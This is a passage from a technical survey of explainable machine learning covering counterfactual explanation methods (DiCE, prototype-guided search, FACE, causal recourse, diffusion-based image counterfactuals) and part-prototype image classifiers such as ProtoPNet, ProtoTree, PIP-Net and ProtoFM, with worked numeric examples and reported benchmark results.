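| Proximity | −*d*(*x*, *x*′) | The closer *x*′ is to *x*, the higher the value |
| Sparsity | 1 − *m*/*n* | *m* of the *n* features have changed |
| Plausibility | *p*(*x*′) ≥ *p*₀ | The density of real data around *x*′ reaches a chosen minimum |
| Diversity | average of *d*(*x*′ᵢ, *x*′ⱼ) over all pairs | The counterfactuals in a set differ from one another |
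| Actionability | *x*′ − *x* ∈ *A*(*x*) | The change belongs to *A*(*x*), the set of changes this person can make |

When a method returns several counterfactuals, Mothilal and colleagues average their proximity and sparsity, and measure validity as the share of distinct counterfactuals that reach the target class. Both counterfactuals in the loan example are valid and have a sparsity of 0.5, but only the one with the higher income is actionable.

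Plausibility is the hardest of the six to compute because nobody knows the true density of the data. Researchers use estimates instead, and different estimates can give different results.

These properties can also conflict. Typical data points often differ from *x* in many features, so a more plausible counterfactual is usually less sparse. Counterfactuals that differ from one another can't all be the closest to *x*. *DiCoFlex* (2025) compares several methods on tabular data and concludes that no method does best on all the usual measures.

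### Several answers instead of one

Random restarts often lead to the same answer again. Mothilal and colleagues developed DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), which searches for *k* counterfactuals together and rewards differences between them. It minimises

(1/*k*) Σ loss(*x*′ᵢ) + (*λ*₁/*k*) Σ *d*(*x*, *x*′ᵢ) − *λ*₂ · det(**K**)

The first two terms are averages of the prediction loss and the distance. The third contains the determinant of a matrix **K**, whose entry for counterfactuals *i* and *j* is 1/(1 + *d*(*x*′ᵢ, *x*′ⱼ)). For two counterfactuals, the determinant is 1 minus the square of the entry for the pair. If they are identical, their distance is 0, so the entry is 1 and the determinant is 0. In the loan example with an income spread of 10, the two counterfactuals are 2.6 apart, which gives a determinant of about 0.92. The third term therefore lowers the sum much more when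 both are offered than when one is offered twice.

DiCE also changes the prediction loss. Wachter's squared loss penalises a score above the target as much as one below it. Mothilal and colleagues instead use a hinge loss, which is zero whenever the score is on the right side of the boundary by a set margin. After the search, DiCE makes the result sparser by restoring slightly changed features to their original values one at a time, as long as the classifier's prediction stays the same.

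Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on four datasets about income, loans, credit risk and bail. Nearly all its counterfactuals were valid and distinct, even when it was asked for ten. On the bail data, most of the ten from the next best method were duplicates or didn't change the decision. To find more diverse counterfactuals, DiCE had to move further from the original input. Its gradient search also needs a model whose score changes smoothly with its inputs, so it doesn't work on decision trees, for example.

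Generating more counterfactuals does not guarantee a useful one. For one person in the bail data, DiCE generated a counterfactual in which the model would have granted bail if they had been Caucasian. In the income data, it generated one that involved getting married, probably because married people in the data earn more.

### Answers that resemble real data

Van Looveren and Klaise (2019) argue in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes* that a counterfactual should resemble real members of its target class, not just real data in general. They give the example of a house that a model values below £500,000. Increasing the number of bedrooms in the model's input may raise the valuation above £500,000, but if the floor area stays the same, the result is unlike the houses that really sell for more than that.

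Their method uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an input into a short latent representation and then reconstructs the input from it. The half that does the compressing is the encoder. For each class, the method takes the *K* examples whose latent representations lie nearest to that of the original input and averages those representations. This average is the class's prototype. The search then minimises a sum of five terms:

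*c* · *L*(pred) + *β* · *L*₁ + *L*₂ + *L*(AE) + *L*(proto)

*L*(pred) is the prediction loss. *L*₁ is the sum of the absolute changes, and *L*₂ is the sum of the squared changes. *L*(AE) grows when the autoencoder reconstructs *x*′ badly, which suggests that *x*′ is unlike the training data. *L*(proto), the squared distance between the latent representation of *x*′ and the prototype of the nearest other class, pulls the search towards typical members of that class.

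On MNIST, a set of small pictures of handwritten digits, the search took 13.1 seconds and 5,158 steps with only the first three terms, and 2.3 seconds and 497 steps with all five. The speedup can be greater for someone who can query a model but not inspect it. Estimating the gradient for one picture takes two queries per pixel, or 1,568 per step. Because the prototype already guides the search toward another class, the search can drop *L*(pred) and query the model only once per step, to check whether the predicted class has changed.

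Van Looveren and Klaise introduced the ratio IM1 to measure plausibility. They train one autoencoder on only the target class and another on only the original class, then divide the first one's reconstruction error on *x*′ by the second one's. A low value means *x*′ looks more like the target class than the original. In one example, the search without a prototype turned a 5 into a supposed 3 that still looked like a 5, with an IM1 of 1.81. With the prototype, it produced a recognisable 6, with an IM1 of 1.04. The prototype also changed the target class, so someone asking "why 5 rather than 3?" would need to specify the target class before the search.

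The method produced less sparse counterfactuals than the plain search did, and it needs a sample of data and a trained encoder. For tabular data, Van Looveren and Klaise replace the encoder with k-d trees, which are indexes for finding nearby examples quickly.

Even a plausible counterfactual may be out of reach. Poyiadzi and colleagues give the example of an unsuccessful mortgage applicant who is told to double their salary, which may be impossible without first gaining new skills. Their method, FACE, looks for a route as well as a destination:

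1. It treats every training example as a point and links points that lie close together. It leaves out links that break a rule, such as one that would make a person younger.
2. It gives each link a length, which is the distance between the two points multiplied by −log *p*, where *p* is the estimated density halfway between them. At a density of 0.5 the multiplier is 0.69, and at 0.05 it is 3.0, so a step through a region with few people counts as more than four times as long.
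3. It selects as possible destinations the points that the classifier puts in the target class with enough confidence and that lie in a dense enough region.
4. It uses Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard way to find shortest routes, to reach the nearest of them.

On MNIST, a route from a 0 to an 8 passed through a series of gradually changing zeros. FACE can return only examples already in its data, and it returns nothing if the rules are too strict. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) runs FACE on only a sample of the data because the memory needed by a common implementation grows with the square of the number of examples. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) extends the approach with a Bayesian network, a model of how the features depend on one another.

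A route through dense regions of the data has people at every point along it, but this doesn't show that anyone has moved along it. A bank's data may contain applicants at every income from 30 to 46 because people work in different occupations, even if few of them move from one end of the range to the other.

### Guaranteed answers and the effects of actions

A gradient search may find no counterfactual even when one exists. Ustun and colleagues remove this uncertainty for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features as the loan formula does. For each feature, they list the changes the person could make and how difficult each would be. An integer programming solver, software that finds the best combination of discrete choices, then picks the easiest set of changes that reaches the target score, or proves that no set does. In their experiments, this took less than a tenth of a second.

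In the loan example, the list for missed payments contains only "no change". If the applicant can raise their income by up to 20 in steps of 1, the solver returns an increase of 16. If they can raise it by at most 10, their best possible score is 2.0 − 0.8 − 1.5 = −0.3, and the solver reports that no change available to them will get them the loan. A bank can run this check on all its refused applicants before it starts using a model. This integer program works only for linear classifiers, and its answer can be wrong if the list of possible changes is wrong.

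All the methods so far treat changing a number in the input as the same thing as acting in the world. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) shows how this can miss an easier option. A model grants a loan if salary plus five times the bank balance reaches $225,000. An applicant has a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000, which makes $200,000. The nearest counterfactual raises the balance by $5,000. But suppose the applicant saves 30% of their salary. A raise of $10,000 would then also add $3,000 to the balance, which makes up the missing $25,000 (10,000 + 5 × 3,000). By the paper's measure of effort, the raise takes about half as much as saving the extra $5,000 directly.

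Karimi and colleagues therefore search for the action that takes the least effort instead of the nearest input. To calculate an action's effects, they need a causal model, a set of equations that describe how each feature depends on the others. They first use the applicant's data to work out what the equations leave unexplained, such as savings above or below the usual 30%. They then set the chosen feature to its new value, and finally recalculate every feature that depends on it. The result is the input that the classifier would receive after the action.

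The causal model also separates features that a person can change directly, such as a bank balance, from those that change only as a result of something else, such as a credit score, and those that never change, such as race. If the bank counts only recent missed payments, the applicant's missed payment belongs in the second group, because it will drop out of the count over time.

In a test on 50 refused applicants from a German credit dataset, the older kind of advice required 39% more effort on average for one classifier and 65% more for another. These figures depend on the causal model being right, and Karimi and colleagues obtained its equations by fitting straight lines to the data. Their method needs complete equations and no hidden common causes. According to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), later work relaxes this requirement by calculating bounds on an action's effect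 instead of a single value.

Some actions, such as changing jobs, alter several features at once. Karimi and colleagues mention this case but leave it for later work.

### Images

Searching over pixel values fails because a photograph has so many of them. A small colour image contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose that changing any one of them by one brightness level, in the right direction, adds 0.001 to the score of the target class. Changing them all this way adds about 150, but a person can't see the difference, so the nearest counterfactual is an adversarial example. Some early work avoided this by swapping regions between real photographs, but most later methods use a generative model, a neural network trained to produce realistic images.

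Many earlier methods used a generative adversarial network, or GAN. Its generator, *G*, turns a short list of numbers, *z*, into an image, and is trained to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. These methods search for a *z* such that the classifier puts *G*(*z*) in the target class. Every candidate image comes from the generator, so invisible noise is much harder to produce. However, *G* must first be able to reproduce the original photograph, and any detail it loses looks like part of the explanation.

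Most recent methods use a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images. The method adds noise to the original photograph and then removes it step by step, while the classifier's gradients steer each step towards the target class. The noise erases enough detail for the content to change, and the model replaces it with realistic detail. But the classifier was trained on clean images and may misclassify noisy ones. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) argues that methods which need a classifier that works on noisy images are fragile. It presents a method that lets the user switch named concepts on or off during the process.

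Other researchers clean the image before the classifier sees it. Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *FiRe*, describe how this approach developed. DiME, an early method, gets a clean image by running the remaining denoising process at every step, which is slow. FastDiME estimates the clean image in a single step, which is faster but less accurate. *MaskDiME* (2026) adds masks based on the classifier's gradients to confine the changes to the regions that matter to the decision.

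FiRe, the newest of these methods, mixes the photograph with a fixed amount of noise and repeatedly improves that one noisy version, instead of moving through decreasing levels of noise as the earlier methods do. After each change, a second network predicts the clean image in one step, and the search stops as soon as the classifier gives the target class a high enough probability. One mask controls where changes can build up in the noisy version. A second mask controls which of those changes appear in the final picture, and everything outside it comes from the original photograph. FiRe took 6.4 minutes to produce 1,000 counterfactuals on a task about smiling faces, about a third of MaskDiME's time.

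In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025), Bender, Herrmann and colleagues point out that a classifier can have accidental quirks even among realistic images, so a small, natural-looking change may exploit a quirk instead of revealing what the classifier generally relies on. To test for this, they trained a copy of each classifier, from a different random start, to imitate the original, and counted how many counterfactuals also changed the copy's prediction.

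For an ordinary classifier of smiling faces, 91% of DiME's successful counterfactuals passed. Bender and colleagues then trained a new classifier on pictures with a small copyright tag that correlated with smiling. DiME still changed the new classifier's answer for 88.5% of the pictures, but only 12.4% of those counterfactuals also worked on the copy.

Their own method, the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer, searches on a smoothed imitation of the classifier, and all its successful counterfactuals passed the same test. This is weaker evidence for the method than it seems, because the test uses another imitation of the classifier, which gives the method an advantage. A counterfactual that fails the test may also accurately reflect a quirk in the original classifier.

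A second experiment gives stronger evidence. A simulated user with perfect knowledge used the counterfactuals to correct the classifier's training data. With the copyright tag, the corrections removed 69.6% of the classifier's errors when the counterfactuals came from the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer and 3% when they came from DiME. The Smooth Counterfactual Explorer also showed that a blond-hair classifier responded both to hair colour and to whether the face looked male or female.

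Other methods filter the classifier's gradients. According to *DocVCE* (2025), which explains classifiers of scanned documents, one earlier method combines these gradients with those of a second classifier that resists adversarial attacks. The resulting image depends partly on the second classifier, which was not used to make the decision being explained.

### Text

Words, unlike the pixels of a photograph, cannot be changed in small steps, so gradient descent may lead to a point between "dull" and "gripping" that corresponds to no word. Methods for text therefore try whole edits, such as replacing a word or having a language model rewrite the sentence, and run the classifier on each result. If a classifier of film reviews labels "the plot was dull" negative and "the plot was gripping" positive, the second sentence is a valid counterfactual that changes one word. A free rewrite usually reads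 better but may change several things, which makes it harder to tell which change affected the label.

### How often the search succeeds

Most comparisons of counterfactual methods for images give each image only one target class. In *Does Target Class Matter?*, Kareem, Bosman and colleagues (2026) took 100 images and asked for a counterfactual of each one in each of the other classes. They tested five methods on nine neural networks, six trained on MNIST and three on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

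Two of the methods come from the software library Alibi. Alibi-CF is close to Wachter's original search, and Alibi-Proto-CF is the prototype method of Van Looveren and Klaise. The other three use a GAN. Min-Edit minimises only the prediction loss, and C-Min-Edit adds a distance term. PIECE changes the features of the picture that would be unusual in the target class.

The table gives the percentage of requests that produced a counterfactual in the target class, and the percentage of pictures for which this succeeded with at least one target class.

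| Method | MNIST, all targets | MNIST, at least one | CIFAR-10, all targets | CIFAR-10, at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-Min-Edit | 69 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| Alibi-Proto-CF | 67 | 100 | 66 | 100 |
| Min-Edit | 62 | 98 | 98 | 100 |
| Alibi-CF | 61 | 77 | 92 | 100 |
| PIECE | 27 | 79 | 75 | 99 |

On MNIST, the success ratio ranged from 0.27 for PIECE to 0.69 for C-Min-Edit. PIECE turned a 4 into a 9 in 57% of attempts but a 7 into a 6 in only 9%. A researcher who picked an easy target for each method would report almost perfect results for three of the five. The person who asks for an explanation usually can't pick an easy target, because the foil comes from their question.

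Kareem and colleagues give three reasons for the failures. Some searches ran out of time, and PIECE's success rate rose for every pair of digits once they excluded those cases. Others seemed to get stuck because their settings restricted the search too much. The rest came from errors in the published code. Only the first two kinds of failure are evidence about the methods, and better settings might prevent many of those.

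The comparison between the Alibi methods and the GAN methods is also imperfect because they run on different software. Kareem and colleagues had to train most of the networks twice, and on CIFAR-10 the accuracy of the two versions differed by up to 5.3 percentage points. Alibi-CF's average was also lowered by one MNIST network that the researchers had converted from another format, on which the method failed almost completely.

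The CIFAR-10 classifiers were only 58% to 84% accurate, against at least 95% on MNIST, and a less accurate classifier's predictions may be easier to change. The higher success rates on CIFAR-10 therefore do not mean that the explanations were better.

Kareem and colleagues also propose a new check on plausibility. Moran's I, a statistic from geography, measures whether neighbouring places have similar values. For an image with *n* pixels it is

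*I* = (*n*/*W*) · Σᵢ Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ (*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)(*x*ⱼ − *x̄*) / Σᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)²

where *x*ᵢ is the brightness of pixel *i* and *x̄* is the average brightness. The weight *w*ᵢⱼ is 1 if pixels *i* and *j* touch, including at a corner, and 0 otherwise, and *W* is the sum of all the weights. Smooth shapes score close to 1, random noise scores about 0, and patterns in which neighbours have opposite values score below 0. In one example, a handwritten 7 scored 0.72. PIECE's attempt to turn it into a 3 scored 0.69, and Alibi-Proto-CF's attempt scored 0.45 because it contained a patch of checkerboard.

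Moran's I detects this kind of defect well and needs no generative model. It doesn't measure whether an image looks like its target class, so an unchanged 7 presented as a 3 would keep its high score. Kareem and colleagues therefore suggest using it alongside other measures to filter out bad images.

Which method was best depended on the plausibility measure. On MNIST, Alibi-Proto-CF had the best average IM1 (1.08, against 3.03 for PIECE) but the worst average Moran's I (0.50, against 0.70 for PIECE), and its images were the least similar to real pictures of the target class. IM1 comes from the same paper as the prototype method, and both favor images that an autoencoder trained on the target class can handle well.

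The measures hardly agreed on individual images either. On MNIST, the correlation between IM1 and similarity to the target class was 0.01, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same ranking. The correlation between Moran's I and similarity was 0.26, and most of that agreement came from Alibi-Proto-CF's poor scores. Kareem and colleagues have not yet asked people which images look realistic, but plan to in a later study.

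## Image classifiers that decide by comparing parts with learned prototypes

A part-prototype model classifies a new photograph by measuring how closely regions of the image resemble example parts learned in training, and it explains its decision by listing those comparisons. The explanation uses patches of real photographs, so the model needs no generator to produce realistic images. Researchers usually test these models on CUB-200-2011 (CUB), a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species that also records where each bird's body parts are.

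### ProtoPNet

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced the prototypical part network, or ProtoPNet, on which most later designs build. It classifies a photograph in five steps:

1. The backbone, a neural network with previous training on other photographs, turns the image into a feature map. This is a grid of 7 by 7 locations with a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers at each one. Each list is a latent representation of one region of the photograph.
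2. Each prototype is a list of the same length. The model calculates the squared distance, *d*², between the prototype and each of the 49 lists in the grid.
3. It converts each distance into a similarity, log((*d*² + 1)/(*d*² + *ε*)), where *ε* is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The smaller the distance, the higher the similarity.
4. For each prototype, it keeps only the highest of the 49 similarities. A red throat therefore counts equally wherever it appears in the picture.
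5. For each class, it multiplies every prototype's similarity by a weight and adds up the results. The class with the highest total is the output.

In one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the bird's head had a similarity of 6.499 to a head prototype of that species, and its wing had a similarity of 4.392 to a wing prototype.

Suppose a model has only two classes, each with one prototype: a red throat for the ruby-throated hummingbird and a rust-coloured back for the rufous hummingbird. The table shows the model's calculation for a new photograph, using natural logarithms, a very small *ε* and ProtoPNet's initial weights.

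| Prototype | Smallest *d*² | Similarity | Weight for ruby-throated | Weight for rufous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red throat | 0.1 | log 11 ≈ 2.40 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Rust-coloured back | 1 | log 2 ≈ 0.69 | −0.5 | 1 |

The ruby-throated hummingbird scores 2.40 − 0.35 = 2.05 and the rufous hummingbird scores 0.69 − 1.20 = −0.51, so the model predicts the ruby-throated.

Training has three stages. In the first, the weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts the backbone and the prototypes to minimise

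classification loss + *λ*₁ · Clst + *λ*₂ · Sep

The cluster cost, Clst, is the squared distance between an image's best-matching region and the nearest prototype of its own class, averaged over the training images. Reducing it gives every image at least one region close to a prototype of the right class. The separation cost, Sep, is the same average for prototypes of other classes, with a minus sign, so reducing it pushes those prototypes away. The negative weights have a similar effect, because a rufous hummingbird that matches the red throat loses points for its own class. Together, the two costs and the negative weights steer each prototype towards a feature that distinguishes its species.

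The second stage is projection. Before this stage, a prototype is a list of numbers that need not match any real image patch. ProtoPNet replaces it with the nearest latent representation of a patch from the training images of the same class. To display the prototype, the software enlarges the 7 by 7 grid of similarities to the size of the training image and cuts out the smallest rectangle containing the top 5% of values.

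Projection could change the model's decisions. Chen and colleagues prove that a correct decision stays the same if projection moves the prototypes only a little and the winning class has a large enough lead. With ten prototypes per class, as in their experiments, the guarantee requires a lead of at least 13.9 points, so it covers only decisions with a very wide margin.

The third stage adjusts only the weights and pushes the negative ones towards zero. This makes the model rely less on reasoning of the form "it is this species because it isn't that one". In the example, removing the negative weights would change the scores to 2.40 and 0.69.

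On photographs cropped to the bird, ProtoPNet was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than an ordinary network with the same backbone, and it was more accurate with two of the six backbones. On uncropped photographs, three separate ProtoPNets were 73% to 76% accurate, and adding their scores together raised accuracy to 81%.

### ProtoTree and ProtoPool

ProtoPNet learns ten prototypes for each class, or 2,000 for the birds in CUB. Nauta and Seifert cite a finding that more than 200 of ProtoPNet's prototypes were identical or looked alike.

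Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020), in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, replace the weighted sum with a decision tree called ProtoTree. Each node holds one prototype. An image goes right if it contains the prototype and left if it doesn't, until it reaches a leaf that gives the class. One path to "scarlet tanager" requires a red chest and a black wing but no black stripe near the eye.

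Gradient descent can't train a tree of yes-or-no decisions, so during training every image follows both branches at every node. The share that goes right is exp(−*d*), where *d* is the distance from the prototype to the nearest region. With the distances from the hummingbird example, the share is 0.73 for the red throat and 0.37 for the rust-coloured back. Each leaf receives the product of the shares along its path, and the output is the average of the leaves' class probabilities, weighted by those products.

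After training, the software deletes leaves that don't favour any class, along with the nodes that led only to them. On CUB this removed about 60% of the prototypes and left 202. A user can then follow just the path to the leaf with the largest share. That path contains about eight prototypes on average, and using it alone gave the same answer as the full calculation for 99.9% of test images.

ProtoTree was 82.2% accurate on CUB, against 79.2% for ProtoPNet, but the comparison is unfair to ProtoPNet. ProtoTree's backbone was larger and was pretrained on photographs of plants and animals, while ProtoPNet's was pretrained on general photographs. ProtoPool, a later model, gained about five percentage points from the same change of backbone.

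The tree also exposes mistakes in what the model has learned. One ProtoTree separated grey catbirds from black terns by checking for a green leaf, because the terns in the training pictures were usually surrounded by sky or water. Prototypes near the top of the tree were sometimes hard to interpret, probably because each has to split a large and varied group of species in two.

In *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment*, Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2021) object that a tree can reach an answer only from features the image lacks. It might choose "sparrow" because a bird has no red feathers, long beak or wide wings, which is true of many other species too. Their model, ProtoPool, uses weighted sums again but lets classes share prototypes. For example, the prothonotary warbler and Wilson's warbler share several prototypes of yellow feathers and have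 others of their own for the head and wings.

Each class in ProtoPool has up to ten slots, and training determines which prototype from a shared pool of 202 fills each slot. At first, every prototype in the pool has an equal probability of filling a given slot. The Gumbel-Softmax technique adds random noise to these probabilities and gradually sharpens them until one prototype has nearly all the probability. A penalty discourages assigning the same prototype to two slots of the same class.

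ProtoPool also changes the similarity score. A prototype of blue sky may match half the locations in a picture and still get a high maximum similarity. ProtoPool therefore subtracts the average similarity over all locations from the maximum, so a prototype that matches everywhere would lose most of its score. In one example, a prototype of black and white striped wings had a maximum of 6.10 and an average of 0.52, so it kept most of its score. With the same backbone and number of prototypes as ProtoTree, ProtoPool was 85.5% accurate.

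### PIP-Net

Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023), in *PIP-Net*, point out that in all these earlier models a single prototype may come to represent unrelated things. The models learn only from class labels, which reward them for treating images of the same class alike. For example, if one class contains pictures with a sun or a dog and the other contains pictures with neither, a person would expect separate prototypes for the sun and the dog, but a model may learn one prototype for both. The classifier would still be accurate, and its explanation would be shorter, but nobody could tell what the prototype meant.

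In PIP-Net, each position in the feature map's lists is itself a prototype, so the model stores no separate prototype lists. At every location, the softmax function turns the list into positive values that add up to 1, and each value is the probability that the region belongs to that prototype. A prototype's presence score for the image is its highest value over all locations, between 0 and 1. PIP-Net also uses a finer grid, with 26 by 26 or 28 by 28 locations depending on the backbone.

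The first stage of training uses no class labels. The software makes two altered versions of each image, with changes small enough that a person would still consider them alike, and trains the network to assign matching regions to the same prototype. The loss for a region is −log(*z*′ · *z*″), where *z*′ and *z*″ are its lists for the two versions and the dot means multiplying them position by position and adding the results. If both lists have 0.9 for "throat" and 0.1 for "wing", the product is 0.82 and the loss is 0.20. The loss is zero only when the network assigns the region entirely to the same prototype in both versions. The network could achieve this by assigning everything to one prototype, so a second loss penalises any prototype that appears nowhere in a batch of images.

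The second stage adds the class labels and learns a scoring sheet. Its weights can't be negative, and more than 99% of them end up at zero. A typical decision on CUB involves about four prototypes for the predicted class and ten across all classes. If an image contains none of the prototypes, every class scores close to zero and PIP-Net can return no prediction. A version trained on cats and dogs, set to accept 95% of pet photographs, also accepted 0.9% of car photographs and 12.9% of bird photographs. PIP-Net detects only whether a part is present, so it can't distinguish classes that differ only in how many copies of a part they have.

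### Models built on vision foundation models

A vision foundation model is a large network, trained on a vast collection of images, that can serve as the backbone for many tasks. In *Tell me why*, Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2025) build ProtoFM on a foundation model that they leave unchanged, training only about a million added parameters. As in PIP-Net, two versions of an image must match the same prototypes. ProtoFM also encourages regions that the foundation model represents similarly to share a prototype.

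ProtoFM drops projection, the step that ties each prototype to one image patch. Turbé and colleagues argue that this step doesn't match how people form concepts, because a person's idea of a wing comes from many wings. Their explanations show several similar patches instead.

The table compares the five models on CUB.

| Model | Backbone | Prototypes in the model | Prototypes for the predicted class | Accuracy |
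|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | ResNet-34 | 2,000 | 10 | 79.2% |
| ProtoTree | ResNet-50, trained on nature photographs | 202 | about 8, on one path | 82.2% |
| ProtoPool | ResNet-50, trained on nature photographs | 202 | up to 10 | 85.5% |
| PIP-Net | ConvNeXt-tiny | 495 | 4 | 84.3% |
| ProtoFM | DINOv2 | 74 | 6 | 86.3% |

DINOv2 with an ordinary linear classifier is 89.6% accurate on the same birds, so using ProtoFM's prototypes instead lowers accuracy by about three points. On car models, ProtoFM was more accurate than the linear classifier, at 92.4% against 88.2%.

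A stronger backbone doesn't by itself produce better prototypes. In *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained the original ProtoPNet with DINOv2 as its backbone and found that its prototypes often showed mostly the same part of the object.

The newest design, *DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026), learns its parts without class labels. It assigns every region of an image to exactly one of 1,024 learned concepts, with at most 16 concepts per image. A second code records how the concept looks in that image, such as what type of wheel a car has. A small neural network, the decoder, uses only these codes to reconstruct the foundation model's summary of the image. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, a linear classifier was 83.2% accurate with the reconstructed summary and 83.4% accurate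 with the original. The reconstruction loses very little useful information, but because the decoder comes between the concepts and the class, a person can no longer add up the concepts' scores by hand.

### Answering "why not?"

Nauta and Seifert point out that a user can answer contrastive questions by reading a part-prototype model, without searching for a new image. In a ProtoTree, the user starts at the leaf that the image reached and follows the path back up to the first node whose other branch leads to the foil. If someone asks why the model chose "scarlet tanager" rather than "northern cardinal", and the cardinal's leaf lies on the "absent" side of the black-wing node, the answer is that the photograph contains a black wing.

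That answer may be incomplete. Without the black wing, the image would enter the cardinal's branch, but a later node might still route it to another species. The user therefore has to check every remaining node on the path to the cardinal leaf. If the tree has several cardinal leaves, there is an answer for each path.

In a scoring sheet, the user looks for prototypes that would have favoured the foil. In the two-prototype ProtoPNet above, the scores are equal when the distances are equal. No region came closer than *d*² = 0.1 to the rust-coloured back prototype, so the model didn't choose "rufous".

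With more prototypes, the answer can involve more than one part. Suppose a PIP-Net has this scoring sheet:

| Prototype | Presence in the photograph | Weight for ruby-throated | Weight for rufous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red throat | 0.9 | 3 | 0 |
| Green back | 1.0 | 2 | 0 |
| Rust-coloured back | 0.1 | 0 | 4 |

The ruby-throated hummingbird scores 4.7 and the rufous scores 0.4. Raising the presence of the rust-coloured back to 1.0 gives the rufous 4.0 points, which is still not enough to change the class. But a bird with a rust-coloured back would not also have a green one, and setting the green back's presence to zero lowers the ruby-throated to 2.7, so the class changes. The sheet shows how the scores are calculated, but the user has to know which parts can occur together.

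Nauta and Seifert recommend experiments on this use of part-prototype models, including generating counterfactuals from them.

### Prototypes that mix concepts

All of these answers depend on a prototype having a clear meaning, which purity measures. For each prototype, Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues take the ten image patches most similar to it and use CUB's records of body parts to check how often the same part appears in them. If nine of the ten patches contain the centre of a wing, the prototype's purity is 0.9. They then average purity over all the prototypes the model uses.

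| Model | Backbone type | Average purity on test images |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | ResNet | 0.14 |
| ProtoPool | ResNet | 0.36 |
| ProtoPNet | ResNet | 0.46 |
| PIP-Net | ResNet | 0.65 |
| PIP-Net | ConvNeXt | 0.93 |

PIP-Net's best-known result, a purity of 93%, is largely due to its ConvNeXt backbone. With a ResNet, which the other models also used, it reached 65%, still clearly the highest. The first stage of training, which uses no class labels, gave a purity of only 60% by itself with ConvNeXt, and 29% with ResNet, which is lower than ProtoPNet's.

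Purity also penalises some prototypes that people would understand. A prototype for "anything bright blue" is clear, but it may match a wing in one photograph and a head in another. Conversely, a prototype that always matches the wing is pure even if the model responds to the wing's colour in some pictures and its outline in others. Nauta and Seifert note that purity is close to coherence, because it compares prototypes with the parts that people chose to label.

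When a prototype is unclear, the simplest remedy is to show more examples of it. PIP-Net displays ten patches for each prototype instead of one, which makes it easier to see when a prototype mixes different features. Another remedy is to explain the similarity. *This Looks Like That, Because … Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) measures how much hue, shape, texture, contrast and saturation each contribute to a match. Users can then see whether the model matched a red throat for its colour or its shape.

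Neither remedy separates concepts that the model has merged. Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Interpretability*, let users split such a prototype in two. Their method, YoursProtoP, starts from a trained PIP-Net:

1. The software looks for prototypes whose best-matching patches form at least two groups, where the patches within each group are all similar to one another. It puts the prototypes with the most dissimilar groups first.
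2. A user confirms that a prototype is mixed and labels some of its patches as concept A or concept B, for example throats and heads.
3. The software copies the part of the network that computes the prototype, so there are now two identical prototypes.
4. It trains one copy to respond to A and the other to B, using patches that belong to other prototypes as examples of neither. The rest of the network stays fixed.
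5. It gives the two prototypes new weights in the scoring sheet and briefly trains those weights.

Michalski and colleagues tested the method on artificial birds whose parts were known exactly and on photographs of birds, cars and pets. Users judged the new prototypes for the photographs. The researchers report more consistent prototypes with no loss of accuracy.

Splitting a prototype changes the classifier as well as its explanation, because the prototype is part of the classifier. The new explanation doesn't clarify why the old model made a past decision, which the original mixed prototype explains more accurately.

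### The argument for explanation by design

Chen and colleagues contrast ProtoPNet with post-hoc methods on the grounds that its explanations "are actually used during classification". Nauta and Seifert express the idea as *f*(*x*) = *e*(*x*) and conclude that the explanation of the model's reasoning is correct by design. The argument rests on four premises:

1. The image affects the class scores only through the prototypes' similarity scores.
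2. The explanation gives those similarity scores and the rule that turns them into a class.
3. A high similarity score means that part of the image resembles the prototype in a way that a person would recognise.
4. The patches in the explanation show what the model compared.

If all four are true, a person who reads the explanation learns why the model chose the class.

In ProtoPNet, ProtoTree, ProtoPool and PIP-Net, the architecture guarantees that the image affects the predicted class only through the similarity scores. It also lets the user see the decision rule, provided they are shown the whole scoring sheet or path and not just the top few prototypes. But *f*(*x*) = *e*(*x*) holds only from the similarity scores onwards. Nauta and Seifert acknowledge that the explanations omit, by design, the backbone's calculations that produce those scores.

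Experiments are needed to test whether a model's similarity scores mean what people take them to mean. ProtoTree's purity of 14% is evidence that its scores do not, although prototypes of colours lower the figure. Nauta and Seifert also cite an experiment in which compressing an image or adding invisible noise drastically reduced ProtoPNet's similarity scores.

According to Nauta and Seifert, the way prototypes are drawn is the only part of the explanation that the model's design doesn't guarantee is correct. Projection ensures that a prototype equals the latent representation of a real image patch, but the software still has to determine which pixels that representation corresponds to. Turbé and colleagues cite studies in which the software often marked the wrong pixels.

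A post-hoc method can satisfy the first two premises as well. Tan, Zhou and Chen (2024), in *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks*, take a finished classifier whose last layer has a list of weights, *v*, for each class. They split this list into prototypes that add up to it exactly:

*v* = *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₖ

Each prototype contributes part of the class score, and the parts add up to the original score, so every decision stays the same. This weakens the objection by Chen and colleagues that prototypes found after training take no part in the model's computation. However, the same list can be split in infinitely many ways. If *v* = *p*₁ + *p*₂, then *v* also equals (*p*₁ + *u*) + (*p*₂ − *u*) for any list *u*. Tan and colleagues choose a split that tends to produce recognisable parts, but the exact sum is not evidence that one prototype means "head" and another "wing".

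## Correctness: whether the explanation is true of the model

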